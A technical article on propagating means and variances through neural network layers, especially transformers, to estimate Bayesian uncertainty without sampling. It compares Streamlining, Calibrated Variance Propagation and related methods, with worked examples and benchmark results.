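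An adapter posterior treats the base model's weights as certain, even though those weights largely determine the model's answers to many questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Samplawski and colleagues' base model was right 91.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 91.8% after.

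## How is a distribution pushed through the layers without sampling?

Variance propagation needs only one full run of the model, while Monte Carlo sampling needs one for every draw of weights. Each layer takes a mean and a variance for every entry of its input vector and computes the same for its output, so the model ends with a mean and a variance for each logit. Every type of layer needs its own formula, and some commonly used formulas can be badly wrong.

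Propagating a distribution through a network without sampling is an older idea than the transformer. Frey and Hinton (1999), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, derived exact means and variances for units that apply a nonlinear function to a Gaussian input. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) used propagated means and variances to train networks with uncertain weights. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, also tracked the covariances between units, and replaced the random draws of variational learning with a single calculation. In tests on nine regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer, their method matched or beat training with ten random draws on eight, by up to 0.35 nats per example in the log probability of held-out data. Postels and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-Free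 Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, applied propagation to trained networks as a substitute for the repeated passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024) extended the technique to transformers in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*. Their method, Streamlining, works with a Gaussian posterior from either variational learning or the Laplace approximation and uses the simplest available formula at almost every layer.

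### Linear layers

A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs, y = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b, where both the weights and the inputs are now uncertain. If they are all independent, then

E[y] = Σⱼ E[wⱼ] E[xⱼ] + E[b]

Var[y] = Σⱼ ( E[wⱼ]² Var[xⱼ] + Var[wⱼ] E[xⱼ]² + Var[wⱼ] Var[xⱼ] ) + Var[b]

If a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.1, and its input has mean 3 and variance 0.5, the variance of their product is 2² × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3² + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.95. The first term, 2, is uncertainty about the input, magnified by the weight. The second, 0.9, comes from uncertainty about the weight and would remain even if the input were certain. Epistemic uncertainty first enters the network through this second term, since the text of a prompt is not in doubt. The term grows with the square of the input, so an uncertain weight matters most when its input is large in magnitude.

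A sum of many roughly independent products of Gaussians is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, even though each product is not. Wu and colleagues checked this on a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The output distributions they calculated agreed closely with 20,000 random samples, both before and after training.

### Activation functions

The nonlinear function in a feed-forward layer acts on each entry separately. Write m and v for the mean and variance of one entry. The delta method replaces the function g with its tangent at m:

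E[y] ≈ g(m)

Var[y] ≈ g′(m)² v

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For an input with mean −1 and variance 1, its tangent is flat, so the delta method gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0. But such an input has a 16% chance of being positive, and the output is then positive too. Frey and Hinton derived the exact values for a Gaussian input:

E[y] = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

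Var[y] = v Φ(m/s) + E[y] (m − E[y])

Here s is the square root of v, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. At m = −1 and s = 1, Φ is 0.159 and φ is 0.242. The mean is therefore −0.159 + 0.242 = 0.083, and the variance is 0.068.

The table also includes ReLU with a positive input mean, and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use. The input variance is 1 throughout.

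| Function | Input mean | Delta method: mean | Delta method: variance | Exact mean | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.068 |
| ReLU | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.751 |
| GELU | −1 | −0.159 | 0.007 | −0.020 | 0.067 |

The delta method loses almost all the variance when the input mean is −1 and overestimates it when the mean is +1. With an input variance of 0.01, the delta method would be nearly exact in every row, because the tangent is a good approximation close to the mean.

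Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derived exact moment formulas for GELU, ReLU and several other functions. The formulas include the covariances between units, which most earlier work had approximated or dropped. They also proved that, for smooth functions, halving the standard deviation of the network's input reduces the error of exact moments by a factor of 16. The delta method's error typically falls by a factor of only 4. In tests on 36 designs of random network, when the input variance was large, the KL divergence from the best Gaussian approximation was typically about 340 times as large for the delta method as for exact moments.

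Even if each layer's mean and variance are computed exactly, the result can be wrong, because each layer passes on a Gaussian and the true distribution may be far from Gaussian. In Kuang and Lin's example, a unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit switches on only when its input is above 3, which never happens. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance, both equal to 1, would give the next unit a 2.3% chance of switching on.

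Li and colleagues chose the delta method anyway, partly because it works for any differentiable function without a new derivation. They compared it with the moment matching of Wu and colleagues on four sets of small images, and the delta method mostly did better. On handwritten digits, it had an accuracy of 97.6% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.027, while moment matching had an accuracy of 94.9% and an ECE of 0.498. An ECE that large at that accuracy suggests that moment matching's average confidence was only about 45%.

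This is weak evidence against exact moments, because the test compares predictions with labels, not with those obtained by sampling from the same posterior. If the posterior is too wide, an accurate calculation produces underconfident predictions, and one that loses variance can score better. That may have happened here, since the experiment used a diagonal Laplace posterior, and samples from Laplace posteriors can land far from the trained weights. Similarly, Kuang and Lin point out that a network trained with propagation can learn to compensate for a wrong formula, so good predictions don't show that the propagated distributions are right.

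Li and colleagues also cite a proof that, for one ReLU, the delta method gives the best Gaussian approximation in total variation, a distance that depends on how much two distributions overlap. That doesn't necessarily make it the best approximation to pass to the next layer. In the ReLU example above, the output is exactly zero 84% of the time, so the delta method's spike at zero overlaps with most of the distribution but has the wrong mean and variance. The next layer adds up thousands of such outputs, and the mean and variance of the sum depend on the means, variances and covariances of those outputs.

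### Correlations and residual connections

Methods for transformers generally use a diagonal covariance, because a full matrix for every token would take far too much memory. Wu and colleagues found that this simplification made little difference. On concrete-strength data, the average log probability of held-out examples was −3.06 with full covariances and −3.07 with variances alone. However, their networks had only one hidden layer, so errors had little chance to build up across layers.

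Kuang and Lin give a case where using a diagonal covariance fails completely. Suppose 1,000 hidden units all copy one input with variance 1, and the next layer averages them. The average equals the input, so its variance is also 1. A diagonal covariance treats the copies as independent and gives a variance of 0.001. Kuang and Lin also found that it underestimated the variance in many of their test networks, including a wide one with trained weights.

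Residual connections create correlations by design. They compute y = x + h(x), where h is the branch that contains the attention or feed-forward step, and the correct variance is

Var[y] = Var[x] + Var[h(x)] + 2 Cov[x, h(x)]

The usual rule for the variance of x + h(x) treats x and h(x) as independent and drops the covariance term, although h(x) is a function of x. If x has variance 1 and h(x) = −0.5x, the output is 0.5x and its variance is 0.25. The rule gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which is five times the true value. If h(x) = 0.5x, the true variance is 2.25, but the rule still gives 1.25.

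Small errors of this kind compound with depth. A transformer with 24 layers has 48 residual connections. If every branch returned −0.05x, the variance would fall to 0.7% of its starting value after all 48, but the independence rule would give a 13% increase. Real branches are not this regular, and their errors may partly cancel. Li and colleagues, who use the rule, call it "potentially harmful" and suggest relaxing it in future work.

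The missing covariance is not always hard to find. If x and z are jointly Gaussian, then

Cov[x, g(z)] = Cov[x, z] · E[g′(z)]

so the covariance passes through the nonlinear function in proportion to its average slope. Kuang and Lin use this identity to get exact variances for a residual connection around a single layer. When the branch has several layers, they carry a copy of x through all of them so that the covariance with x stays available. This needs a full covariance matrix at every step. Their formulas also don't cover softmax, so they can't handle the attention branch, and they describe that case as apparently still open.

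### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation takes a vector with D entries and computes

yᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − x̄) / √(s² + ε) + βᵢ

where x̄ is the average of the entries and s² is their variance around that average. The scale γᵢ and shift βᵢ are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Note that s² describes how much the entries of one vector differ from each other, which is separate from the uncertainty about each entry.

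Li and colleagues treat this layer as linear. They compute s² from the mean vector and hold it fixed, so the mean of the output is the normalised mean vector, as in the mean network. Every other step in Streamlining also computes its output mean from means alone. The linear rule multiplies means by means, the delta method applies g to the mean, the residual rule adds two means, and the fixed-attention rule computes attention weights from means. Every propagated mean, up to and including the logits, therefore equals the value in the mean network, so the variances can change the prediction only at the final softmax.

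Holding s² fixed also gives impossible variances. Before the scale and shift, the entries of a normalised vector have an average square of 1 for any input. Suppose the mean vector has s² = 1 and each entry is uncertain with variance 3. Streamlining divides by 1, which leaves the means and variances unchanged, so the average squared entry is 1 + 3 = 4 instead of 1.

Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, correct this by replacing s² with its expected value:

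E[s²(x)] = s²(m) + (1 − 1/D) · v̄

Here m is the mean vector and v̄ is the average variance of its entries. The formula holds because the expected square of an uncertain number is its squared mean plus its variance. The factor 1 − 1/D accounts for subtracting x̄. In the example, with D large, the expected value is 1 + 3 = 4, so the layer divides by 2. The means halve, the variances fall to 0.75, and the average squared entry is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, as required. Many recent language models normalise without subtracting x̄, and the same argument works for them without the factor.

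With this rule, the more uncertain a vector is, the more its normalised mean shrinks and the weaker its effect on the layers above. This can pull the logits closer together for inputs that depend on uncertain weights without affecting other inputs, which can change how answers rank by confidence.

Wieczorek and colleagues tested the new rule on random vectors whose means had a spread of about 1 and whose variances averaged 2.5. For such vectors, Streamlining's formula should overstate the variances by a factor of about 3.5. The new rule closely matched the results from 4,000 random samples, while Streamlining overstated both the variances and the size of the means, by more as the input variance grew. The new rule also had a smaller error than Streamlining on activations from trained transformers.

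### The output softmax

Sampling takes little computation at the last step, because it involves one vector and no further layers. Wieczorek and colleagues draw sets of logits from the propagated Gaussian, apply softmax to each and average the probabilities. The same draws could be used to decompose the entropy, and so estimate the epistemic part of the uncertainty, without running the model again.

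Li and colleagues use a formula instead. With two possible tokens, where the gap between their logits has mean m and variance v, it amounts to an ordinary softmax with the gap reduced to

m / √(1 + πv/8)

In the earlier example, the leading token's logit was either 0 or 4.4 above the other, so the gap has mean 2.2 and variance 4.84. The formula reduces the mean gap to 1.29, which gives the leading token a probability of 0.78. The correct probability is 0.74, and the mean network gives 0.90. A Gaussian summary of the logits therefore recovers most of the correction in this case, even though the true distribution has just two values.

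A diagonal covariance is a problem here too, because it treats the logits as independent. If the uncertain weights raise or lower all the logits by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, but the independence assumption turns this shared movement into uncertainty about which logit is largest.

### Fitted scaling factors

Wieczorek and colleagues call their full method Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP). It combines the new normalisation rule with exact moments for activation functions, but keeps the diagonal covariance, the independence rule for residual connections and the fixed-attention rule. To offset the errors these approximations cause, it multiplies the variances by a fitted factor before each layer where variance affects the mean, and again at the logits. With all weights frozen, it chooses the factors that maximise the probability of the correct answers in a held-out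 set. Streamlining, by contrast, fits a single factor at the output.

Some fitted values are extreme. The factor at the logits was above 100 for one model and below 0.1 for the same type of model on another task. After corrections of that size, the final variance is no longer a direct estimate of the posterior's variance, because its scale comes from fitting to the labels.

The researchers had also tuned the width of the posterior. They trained the models with IVON, and for CIFAR-100 they set the number of examples in its formula to 5 million, although the dataset has only 50,000 training images. This makes each weight's standard deviation about ten times smaller than the true count would. With its overall width set by tuning, the posterior contributes only the pattern of which weights are more uncertain than others and which inputs rely on them.

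### How it compares with the mean network and with sampling

Wieczorek and colleagues ran six benchmarks. Three were image classification tasks, with one convolutional network and two vision transformers. The other three used transformers that take an image and text: ViLT, with 118 million weights, and BEiT-3, with about 227 million. In VQAv2 the model answers questions about photographs by choosing from 3,129 answers, and in NLVR2 it judges whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. The table gives the coverage at 0.5% risk, which allows one wrong answer in 200.

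| Benchmark | Mean network | Streamlining | 2 samples | 4 samples | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.1% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 39.2% | 36.7% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small ViT | 16.8% | 19.9% | 15.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| VQAv2, BEiT-3 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 17.3% |
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | 8.5% | 8.2% | 10.7% | 14.0% | 14.6% |
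| VQAv2, ViLT | 2.4% | 2.6% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

CVP raised coverage on NLVR2 to 14.6%, from 8.2% with Streamlining, and raised ViLT's coverage on VQAv2 from 2.6% to 10.8%. The VQAv2 gain is much larger than the variation between training runs, but the NLVR2 gain is only about twice its standard error. Both are best-case figures because the confidence threshold used to measure coverage is chosen on the test questions.

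Streamlining did about as well as the mean network with temperature scaling. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the area under the risk-coverage curve was the same for both, and the ECE was 0.031 for Streamlining and 0.030 for temperature scaling. Fitting a scaling factor may explain some of the gain over sampling that Li and colleagues reported for Streamlining, because they fitted one only for Streamlining. On CIFAR-100, for example, they reported an ECE of 0.023 for Streamlining and 0.047 for 50 samples from the same posterior, with equal accuracy.

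On average, two samples gave a worse risk-coverage curve than the mean network and lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%, because each draw disturbs the weights and two draws are too few to average the disturbance out. Four samples did better, and CVP did better still, in roughly the time of two or three runs. CVP had a smaller area under the curve than four samples on all six benchmarks, but its lead in coverage at 0.5% risk is clear only for BEiT-3 on VQAv2 and for the small CIFAR-10 model. Four samples had the lower ECE for both models on VQAv2.

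The comparison stops at four samples, but the three models that combine images and text had already been tested with 64. Wieczorek and colleagues ran those tests in the earlier study of visual question answering from which the models came. They reported results for plain averaging and for a risk-averse score, which is the average probability of the top answer minus its standard deviation.

| Benchmark | 4 samples | CVP | 64 samples, plain average | 64 samples, risk-averse |
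|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, ViLT | 10.5% | 10.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| VQAv2, BEiT-3 | 15.6% | 17.3% | 17.2% | 18.1% |
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | 14.0% | 14.6% | 10.6% | 15.4% |

With ViLT, 64 samples clearly do better than CVP. With BEiT-3 on VQAv2, the two are level under plain averaging. The NLVR2 row shows how noisy this measure is, because 64 samples score below four there and are very unlikely to be worse in reality. The 64-sample figures also come from three training runs, and the others from five. At a risk of 1%, where the measure is steadier, 64 samples with plain averaging covered 22.2% of NLVR2 and CVP covered 23.5%. With ViLT, sampling again led, by 19.2% to 17.4%. One run of CVP therefore gives much of the benefit of heavy sampling, and on some models nearly all of it.

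Both approaches fall far short of what a perfect ranking would allow. BEiT-3 with CVP answers 83.8% of NLVR2 questions correctly, so with a perfect ranking it could answer about 84% of them at this risk, but it can answer only 14.6%.

Ablations that remove one part of the method at a time show that CVP depends on its parts working together. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the full method scored slightly lower in these runs than in the main ones.

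| Version | Coverage at 0.5% risk | Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full CVP | 19.1% | 6.20 |
| With Streamlining's normalisation rule | 16.3% | 6.34 |
| With the delta method for activations | 17.4% | 6.29 |
| With one fitted factor, at the output | 16.6% | 6.48 |
| With no fitted factors | 17.2% | 6.46 |
| Streamlining | 15.4% | 6.39 |
| Streamlining with per-layer factors | 15.6% | 6.35 |

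The normalisation rule accounts for the largest drop in coverage. But without the per-layer factors, the better formulas gave a larger area under the curve than the mean network, which scored 6.39, so the raw variances are apparently too inaccurate to help across the whole curve without rescaling. The same factors did little for Streamlining, where the variances can't influence the means, so rescaling alone isn't enough either.

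The ablations don't vary the diagonal covariance or the independence rule at residual connections, so the experiments don't show how much of the remaining gap to sampling comes from those simplifications. Wieczorek and colleagues suggest block-structured or low-rank covariances as a next step. They tested only encoder-style models, which read the whole input at once and choose from a fixed set of answers, and they leave models that generate text token by token to future work. Li and colleagues applied Streamlining to GPT-2, a small text generator, but only after fine-tuning it for classification.

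## What goes wrong at attention, and how do methods get round it?

Uncertainty is easy to propagate through a linear layer because the quantities it multiplies are roughly independent and its output is close to Gaussian. Neither assumption holds for attention, so Streamlining and CVP both compute attention weights from means alone and let only the values vary. This fixed-attention rule keeps the calculation simple, but it ignores any uncertainty about which words the model should attend to.

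### Scores multiply two quantities that share an input

The weights of a linear layer played no part in producing its input, so treating the two as independent is reasonable. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and the network computes both from the same token vectors. Wieczorek and colleagues point out that this makes the scores quadratic in the input. If the rows of X are the token vectors, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, the scores are

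X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d

Suppose a token attends to itself, its vector is a single number x with mean 0 and variance 1, and its query and key both equal x. The score is then x², which has mean 1 and variance 2 and is never negative. A calculation that treats the query and key as independent gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the mean network gives a score of 0. For a query q and a key k that are jointly Gaussian, the correct formulas are

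E[qk] = E[q] E[k] + Cov[q, k]

Var[qk] = E[q]² Var[k] + E[k]² Var[q] + Var[q] Var[k] + 2 E[q] E[k] Cov[q, k] + Cov[q, k]²

A diagonal covariance drops every term that contains Cov[q, k].

The scores that enter one softmax also share a query, so they tend to move together. As with the logits, only the differences between them affect the output. If two scores each have variance 2, their difference has variance 4 when they are independent, but 0.4 when their correlation is 0.9. A method that stores only the two variances can't distinguish these cases.

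### Softmax turns a Gaussian into something else

In "The nurse phoned the doctor because she was late", an attention head might link "she" to either noun. Suppose that, under the posterior over the model's weights, the score for "nurse" minus the score for "doctor" is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. If the head attends only to these two words, the attention weight on "nurse" is the sigmoid of that difference, 1 / (1 + exp(−difference)).

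The resulting distribution has two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98, and a dip at 0.5. In about half of the posterior, one noun gets more than 80% of the attention. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would peak at 0.5 and put 11% of its probability on impossible weights, below 0 or above 1. Li and colleagues say they don't propagate uncertainty through the queries and keys because pushing a distribution through softmax needs further approximation, and the result would not be close to Gaussian anyway. They point to work on transformers without a softmax as a possible remedy.

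Sampling takes little compute at the output softmax but a lot at attention, which has a score for every pair of tokens in every head of every layer. A model with 24 layers of 16 heads each computes 384 million scores for a text of 1,000 tokens, and it has to compute them again for each extra sample.

### The fixed-attention rule on two keys

The rule computes the attention weights αⱼ from the mean queries and keys, and then treats the output as a weighted sum with known weights:

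E[y] = Σⱼ αⱼ E[vⱼ]

Var[y] = Σⱼ αⱼ² Var[vⱼ]

To see what this leaves out, suppose the values are +1 for "nurse" and −1 for "doctor", both known exactly. The mean scores are equal, so both attention weights are 0.5, and the rule gives an output of 0 with variance 0.

The true output is the difference between the two attention weights, which equals tanh(d / 2), where d is the difference between the two attention scores. Its mean is 0, but its variance is 0.39, which is a standard deviation of 0.63 on a scale from −1 to +1. Plausible versions of the model therefore differ widely in whom they take the pronoun to refer to, yet the rule assigns zero variance to an intermediate output that few of them would produce.

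The variance of an attention output has two parts: the variation caused by attending to different words, and the uncertainty in the values, averaged over the possible attention patterns. The rule omits the first part and evaluates the second at a single pattern. If each value in the example had a variance of 0.1, the rule would give an output variance of 0.05. The correct figure is 0.46, of which 0.39 comes from attention and 0.07 from the values. The values contribute 0.07 rather than 0.05 because most of the plausible patterns weight the words unevenly, and an uneven average cancels less of the values' uncertainty.

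The rule can also get the mean wrong. If the score difference has mean 2 instead of 0, the rule gives an output of 0.76, as the mean network would. The true mean is 0.55, with a variance of 0.25.

CVP's fitted scaling factors can't repair this, because they only multiply variances and can't supply a missing one. However, CVP can make attention less confident indirectly, because its normalisation rule shrinks the mean of an uncertain vector and the attention scores are quadratic in those means. If uncertainty halves every token's normalised mean, the scores fall to a quarter (ignoring any constant offsets in the queries and keys), and the attention weights become more even. Streamlining doesn't have this effect, because its means always equal those of the mean network.

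There is little direct evidence on how much the rule worsens predictions in practice. CVP's ablations all kept the rule. Li and colleagues came closer to testing it when they fine-tuned a vision transformer on five image datasets, with a posterior over the attention layers of its last two blocks. Monte Carlo sampling lets the queries and keys in those layers vary, while Streamlining ignores their uncertainty. With a variational posterior, Streamlining still gave the correct labels a higher average log probability than Monte Carlo sampling with 50 samples on all five datasets. On the hardest dataset, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects, Streamlining's loss was 1.08 nats per image, against 1.14 for sampling.

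This suggests that ignoring uncertainty in attention does little damage when only two layers are uncertain, but it is weaker evidence about a posterior that covers the whole model. Streamlining's fitted scaling factor may again explain part of its lead. Image classification may also be an easy test, because many patches of a picture carry the same evidence about its label, while the meaning of a sentence can depend on one link between two words.

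### Errors that tokens share

The fixed-attention rule fails in a second way, even when the attention weights are known exactly. Its formula for Var[y] adds the variances of the values as if the tokens were independent. When a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, each αⱼ is 1/n, so if the values have equal variances, the formula gives an output variance 1/n as large. With 100 tokens, the variance falls by a factor of 100.

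Independent errors would cancel like this, but every token's value comes from the same uncertain matrix W_V. If a weight in that matrix is too high, it is too high for all 100 tokens. Suppose each value has variance 1 and the errors of any two tokens have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

With ρ = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 0.505, about fifty times the rule's 0.01. If the weights are independent with equal variance and the token vectors have equal length, ρ is the cosine similarity between two token vectors. The rule therefore understates uncertainty most when a head averages broadly over similar tokens.

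Part of this error has an exact remedy. Averaging the values gives the same result as averaging the token vectors first and multiplying by W_V afterwards:

Σⱼ αⱼ W_V xⱼ = W_V Σⱼ αⱼ xⱼ

In the second form, each uncertain weight appears only once, so the ordinary rule for linear layers handles its variance correctly. However, this form averages token vectors rather than the shorter value vectors. If a head uses values of 128 numbers and token vectors of 4,096, for example, the averaging step is 32 times as large.

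The remedy doesn't cover uncertainty that the token vectors already carry from earlier layers. Those layers apply the same weights to every token, so their errors are shared across tokens too, and tracking them requires a covariance for every pair of entries across all the token vectors. Wieczorek and colleagues rule this out because it needs too much memory. For a typical vision transformer with 196 image patches and vectors of 768 numbers, they estimate that it would take around 100,000 times as much memory as ordinary activations. Monte Carlo sampling doesn't need these covariances, because each draw applies one sampled matrix to all the tokens.

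### Letting the scores vary

Bergna and colleagues' method for activation-space uncertainty keeps the weights fixed and gets its variance from unfamiliar activations, but it has the same problem at attention. An appendix to their paper gives both options for a transformer. One is the fixed-attention rule, and the other gives the attention scores a variance and propagates it in three steps.

First comes the variance of each score, where symbols outside Var[ ] stand for means and h runs over the d entries of the query and key:

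Var[aᵢⱼ] = (1/d) Σₕ ( qᵢₕ² Var[kⱼₕ] + kⱼₕ² Var[qᵢₕ] + Var[qᵢₕ] Var[kⱼₕ] )

The delta method then takes this through softmax:

Var[αᵢⱼ] = αᵢⱼ² ( (1 − αᵢⱼ)² Var[aᵢⱼ] + Σₘ αᵢₘ² Var[aᵢₘ] ), summing over m ≠ j

Finally, the output is a sum of products of uncertain attention weights and uncertain values:

Var[yᵢ] = Σⱼ ( Var[αᵢⱼ] vⱼ² + αᵢⱼ² Var[vⱼ] + Var[αᵢⱼ] Var[vⱼ] )

In the example with the nurse and the doctor, suppose the two scores are independent, each with variance 2. The delta method gives each attention weight a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1, while the true variance is 0.10. The last step then gives an output variance of 0.50, reasonably close to the correct 0.39.

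That agreement is partly luck. The last step treats the two attention weights as independent, although they add up to one, so one must fall when the other rises. When the values have opposite signs, this mistake halves the variance, which offsets some of the delta method's overestimate. If both values are +1, the true output is always 1 and its variance is 0, but the formula still gives 0.50. The error grows with the square of the component the values share.

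Bergna and colleagues found that variances could grow quickly with the number of layers under this option. They attribute this to uncertainty multiplying through both the scores and the queries, keys and values. If a query and a key each have one entry, with mean 1 and variance u, the formula for the scores gives a variance of 2u + u². Raising u fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, then raises the score's variance more than sixfold, from 1.25 to 8.

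Some of the growth may come from the delta method rather than from attention itself. An attention weight's true variance can't exceed 0.25, but the delta method's estimate can. If the score difference in the example had variance 16, the method would give each attention weight a variance of 1, while the true variance is 0.16. A softmax rule that kept its estimates within the 0.25 limit might therefore limit the growth better, but Bergna and colleagues don't report trying one.

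They chose the fixed-attention rule for their experiments, which amounts to assuming, in their words, that "the model knows where to look" and is uncertain only about what it finds there. The rule was much faster, and in theory a modified version of FlashAttention, a widely used method that computes attention without storing the full table of weights, could calculate the squared attention weights with no extra overhead. They thought tracking full covariances could stop the growth, but the vectors in a large language model are too long for this. Low-rank approximations either had the same problem or required too much computation.

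That is a sensible engineering decision, since a variance that grows without control is useless for ranking answers. It is harder to defend as a description of the model's uncertainty, because in a Bayesian model the query and key matrices have a posterior like all the others, and nothing in the training data makes their values more certain than those of the value matrix.

### Approximating the average of softmax

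A more accurate treatment of softmax is one alternative to fixing the attention weights. Researchers have worked on this mainly for the output layer, where the same integral gives the posterior predictive probabilities. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, start by writing softmax in terms of differences between scores:

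αₖ = 1 / ( 1 + Σᵢ exp(−(aₖ − aᵢ)) ), summing over i ≠ k

They then apply the two-token formula that Streamlining uses at the output to each difference separately, which gives

E[αₖ] ≈ 1 / ( 1 + Σᵢ exp( −(mₖ − mᵢ) / √(1 + πsₖᵢ²/8) ) )

where mₖ is the mean of score k and sₖᵢ² is the variance of the difference between scores k and i. Lu and colleagues offer three versions. The most complete includes the covariance between the two scores, so movements that they share cancel, as they should. A simpler one adds the two variances as if the scores were independent. The simplest uses only the variance of score k, which turns the formula into an ordinary softmax with its own temperature for each score. In all three, the results no longer add up to exactly one, so a final step rescales them.

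The approximation requires a Gaussian over the weights of a trained network, but no retraining. Lu and colleagues got their best results by using the inverse of the curvature matrix as the Gaussian's covariance, as in the Laplace approximation. They also tune two temperatures on held-out data. On standard classification benchmarks, their method's predictions were competitive with those of ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks, and it detected unfamiliar inputs better than many of them.

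In the two-key example with a mean score difference of 2, the most complete version gives an average output of 0.55, which matches the exact answer to two decimals, while the fixed-attention rule gives 0.76. The formula spreads attention more evenly where the scores are uncertain, as a correct average should.

However, it provides no variance. When the mean difference is 0, it gives two attention weights of 0.5, as the fixed-attention rule does, and the disagreement between plausible models is lost again. It would also take much more computation inside a transformer, because in all three versions the scaling differs between attention weights, so each weight needs its own sum of exponentials. A query that attends to 1,000 tokens needs about a million exponentials instead of 1,000.

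An even simpler shortcut is to average the top and bottom of the softmax fraction separately, using the fact that the average of exp(a) for a Gaussian score a with mean m and variance s² is exactly exp(m + s²/2). This can give badly wrong results. Take two scores with equal means, one known exactly and the other with variance 4. By symmetry, each word should get half of the attention on average, but the shortcut gives 88% to the word with the uncertain score, because variance increases the average of the exponential. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer*, propagate distributions through the layers for a related purpose, to correct attention scores that become distorted when training adds noise for privacy.

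Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, explain when averaging the top and bottom separately is safe. It is exact if the sum at the bottom is constant, and its error shrinks as the variance of that sum does. They therefore replace the exponential with a bounded function φ, either the sigmoid or the cumulative normal distribution, and use φ(aₖ) / Σᵢ φ(aᵢ) in place of softmax. The cumulative normal has an exact average over a Gaussian score, Φ(m / √(1 + s²)), and an exact average square as well. For the sigmoid p(a), a close approximation to the variance is

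Var[p(a)] ≈ p̄ (1 − p̄) (1 − 1/√(1 + πs²/8))

where p̄ is the average of the sigmoid. With only two words, softmax is itself a sigmoid of the score difference, so this formula applies directly to the example. The table compares it with the propagation rules. The two scores are independent with variance 2 each, and the values are +1 and −1.

| Method | Output mean, equal scores | Output variance, equal scores | Output mean, scores 2 apart | Output variance, scores 2 apart |
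|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Fixed-attention rule | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Uncertain scores with the delta method | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Sigmoid formulas | 0 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The delta method overstates the variance when attention is evenly divided and understates it by almost two thirds when attention leans towards one word, so no single scaling factor could correct both cases. The sigmoid formulas are accurate in both, but they don't extend to softmax over three or more words.

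With more words, an attention layer needs to know how the attention weights vary together as well as how much each one varies. Mucsányi and colleagues offer a route to this, because they also fit a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. If ᾱⱼ is the average attention weight on word j and γ is the Dirichlet's total concentration, which is larger when the weights are better known, then known values vⱼ give an output variance of

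( Σⱼ ᾱⱼ vⱼ² − (Σⱼ ᾱⱼ vⱼ)² ) / (γ + 1)

This is zero when all the values are equal, as it should be, and takes no more work than averaging the values and their squares. But it imposes a single correlation pattern, in which each weight rises at the expense of all the others, so it can't represent two words gaining attention together.

Mucsányi and colleagues apply this approach only at the output of image classifiers, where it produced better uncertainty estimates than sampling through softmax. Using it at attention would require training a transformer with the new function in place of softmax, and the formulas would still need good variances and covariances for the attention scores.

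### Attention weights as random variables

One can make the attention weights random and learn their distribution directly, instead of deriving it from the posterior over the matrices. "Bayesian Attention Modules" (Fan et al., 2020) does this by replacing each exponential in the attention softmax with a positive random number whose mean equals that exponential. It then divides by the sum as usual, so the random weights always add up to one.

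In one version the random numbers follow a Weibull distribution, which they chose because a draw from it is a simple function of a uniform random number u between 0 and 1:

S = λ (−log u)^(1/κ)

Here the score determines λ, and κ determines how much S varies relative to its mean. Since S is a smooth function of λ, ordinary gradient training still works. The training objective includes a KL penalty that keeps the random weights close to a prior, which the network can compute from the keys. The penalty has an exact formula when the prior is a gamma distribution.

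This avoids both difficulties at attention, because it does not require multiplying uncertain queries and keys or forcing the softmax output into a Gaussian shape. Fan and colleagues reported consistent gains over ordinary attention in translation, image captioning, visual question answering and language understanding. Zhang and colleagues extended the idea in 2021 by linking the random attention weights of successive layers, and showed how to convert a pretrained model. They reported better accuracy and uncertainty estimates on language tasks, and more resistance to inputs designed to mislead the model.

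Both methods can use the average attention weights in a single run, but measuring the spread of the outputs requires repeated runs with newly sampled weights. Training takes only modestly more compute, since the existing scores supply most of the parameters.

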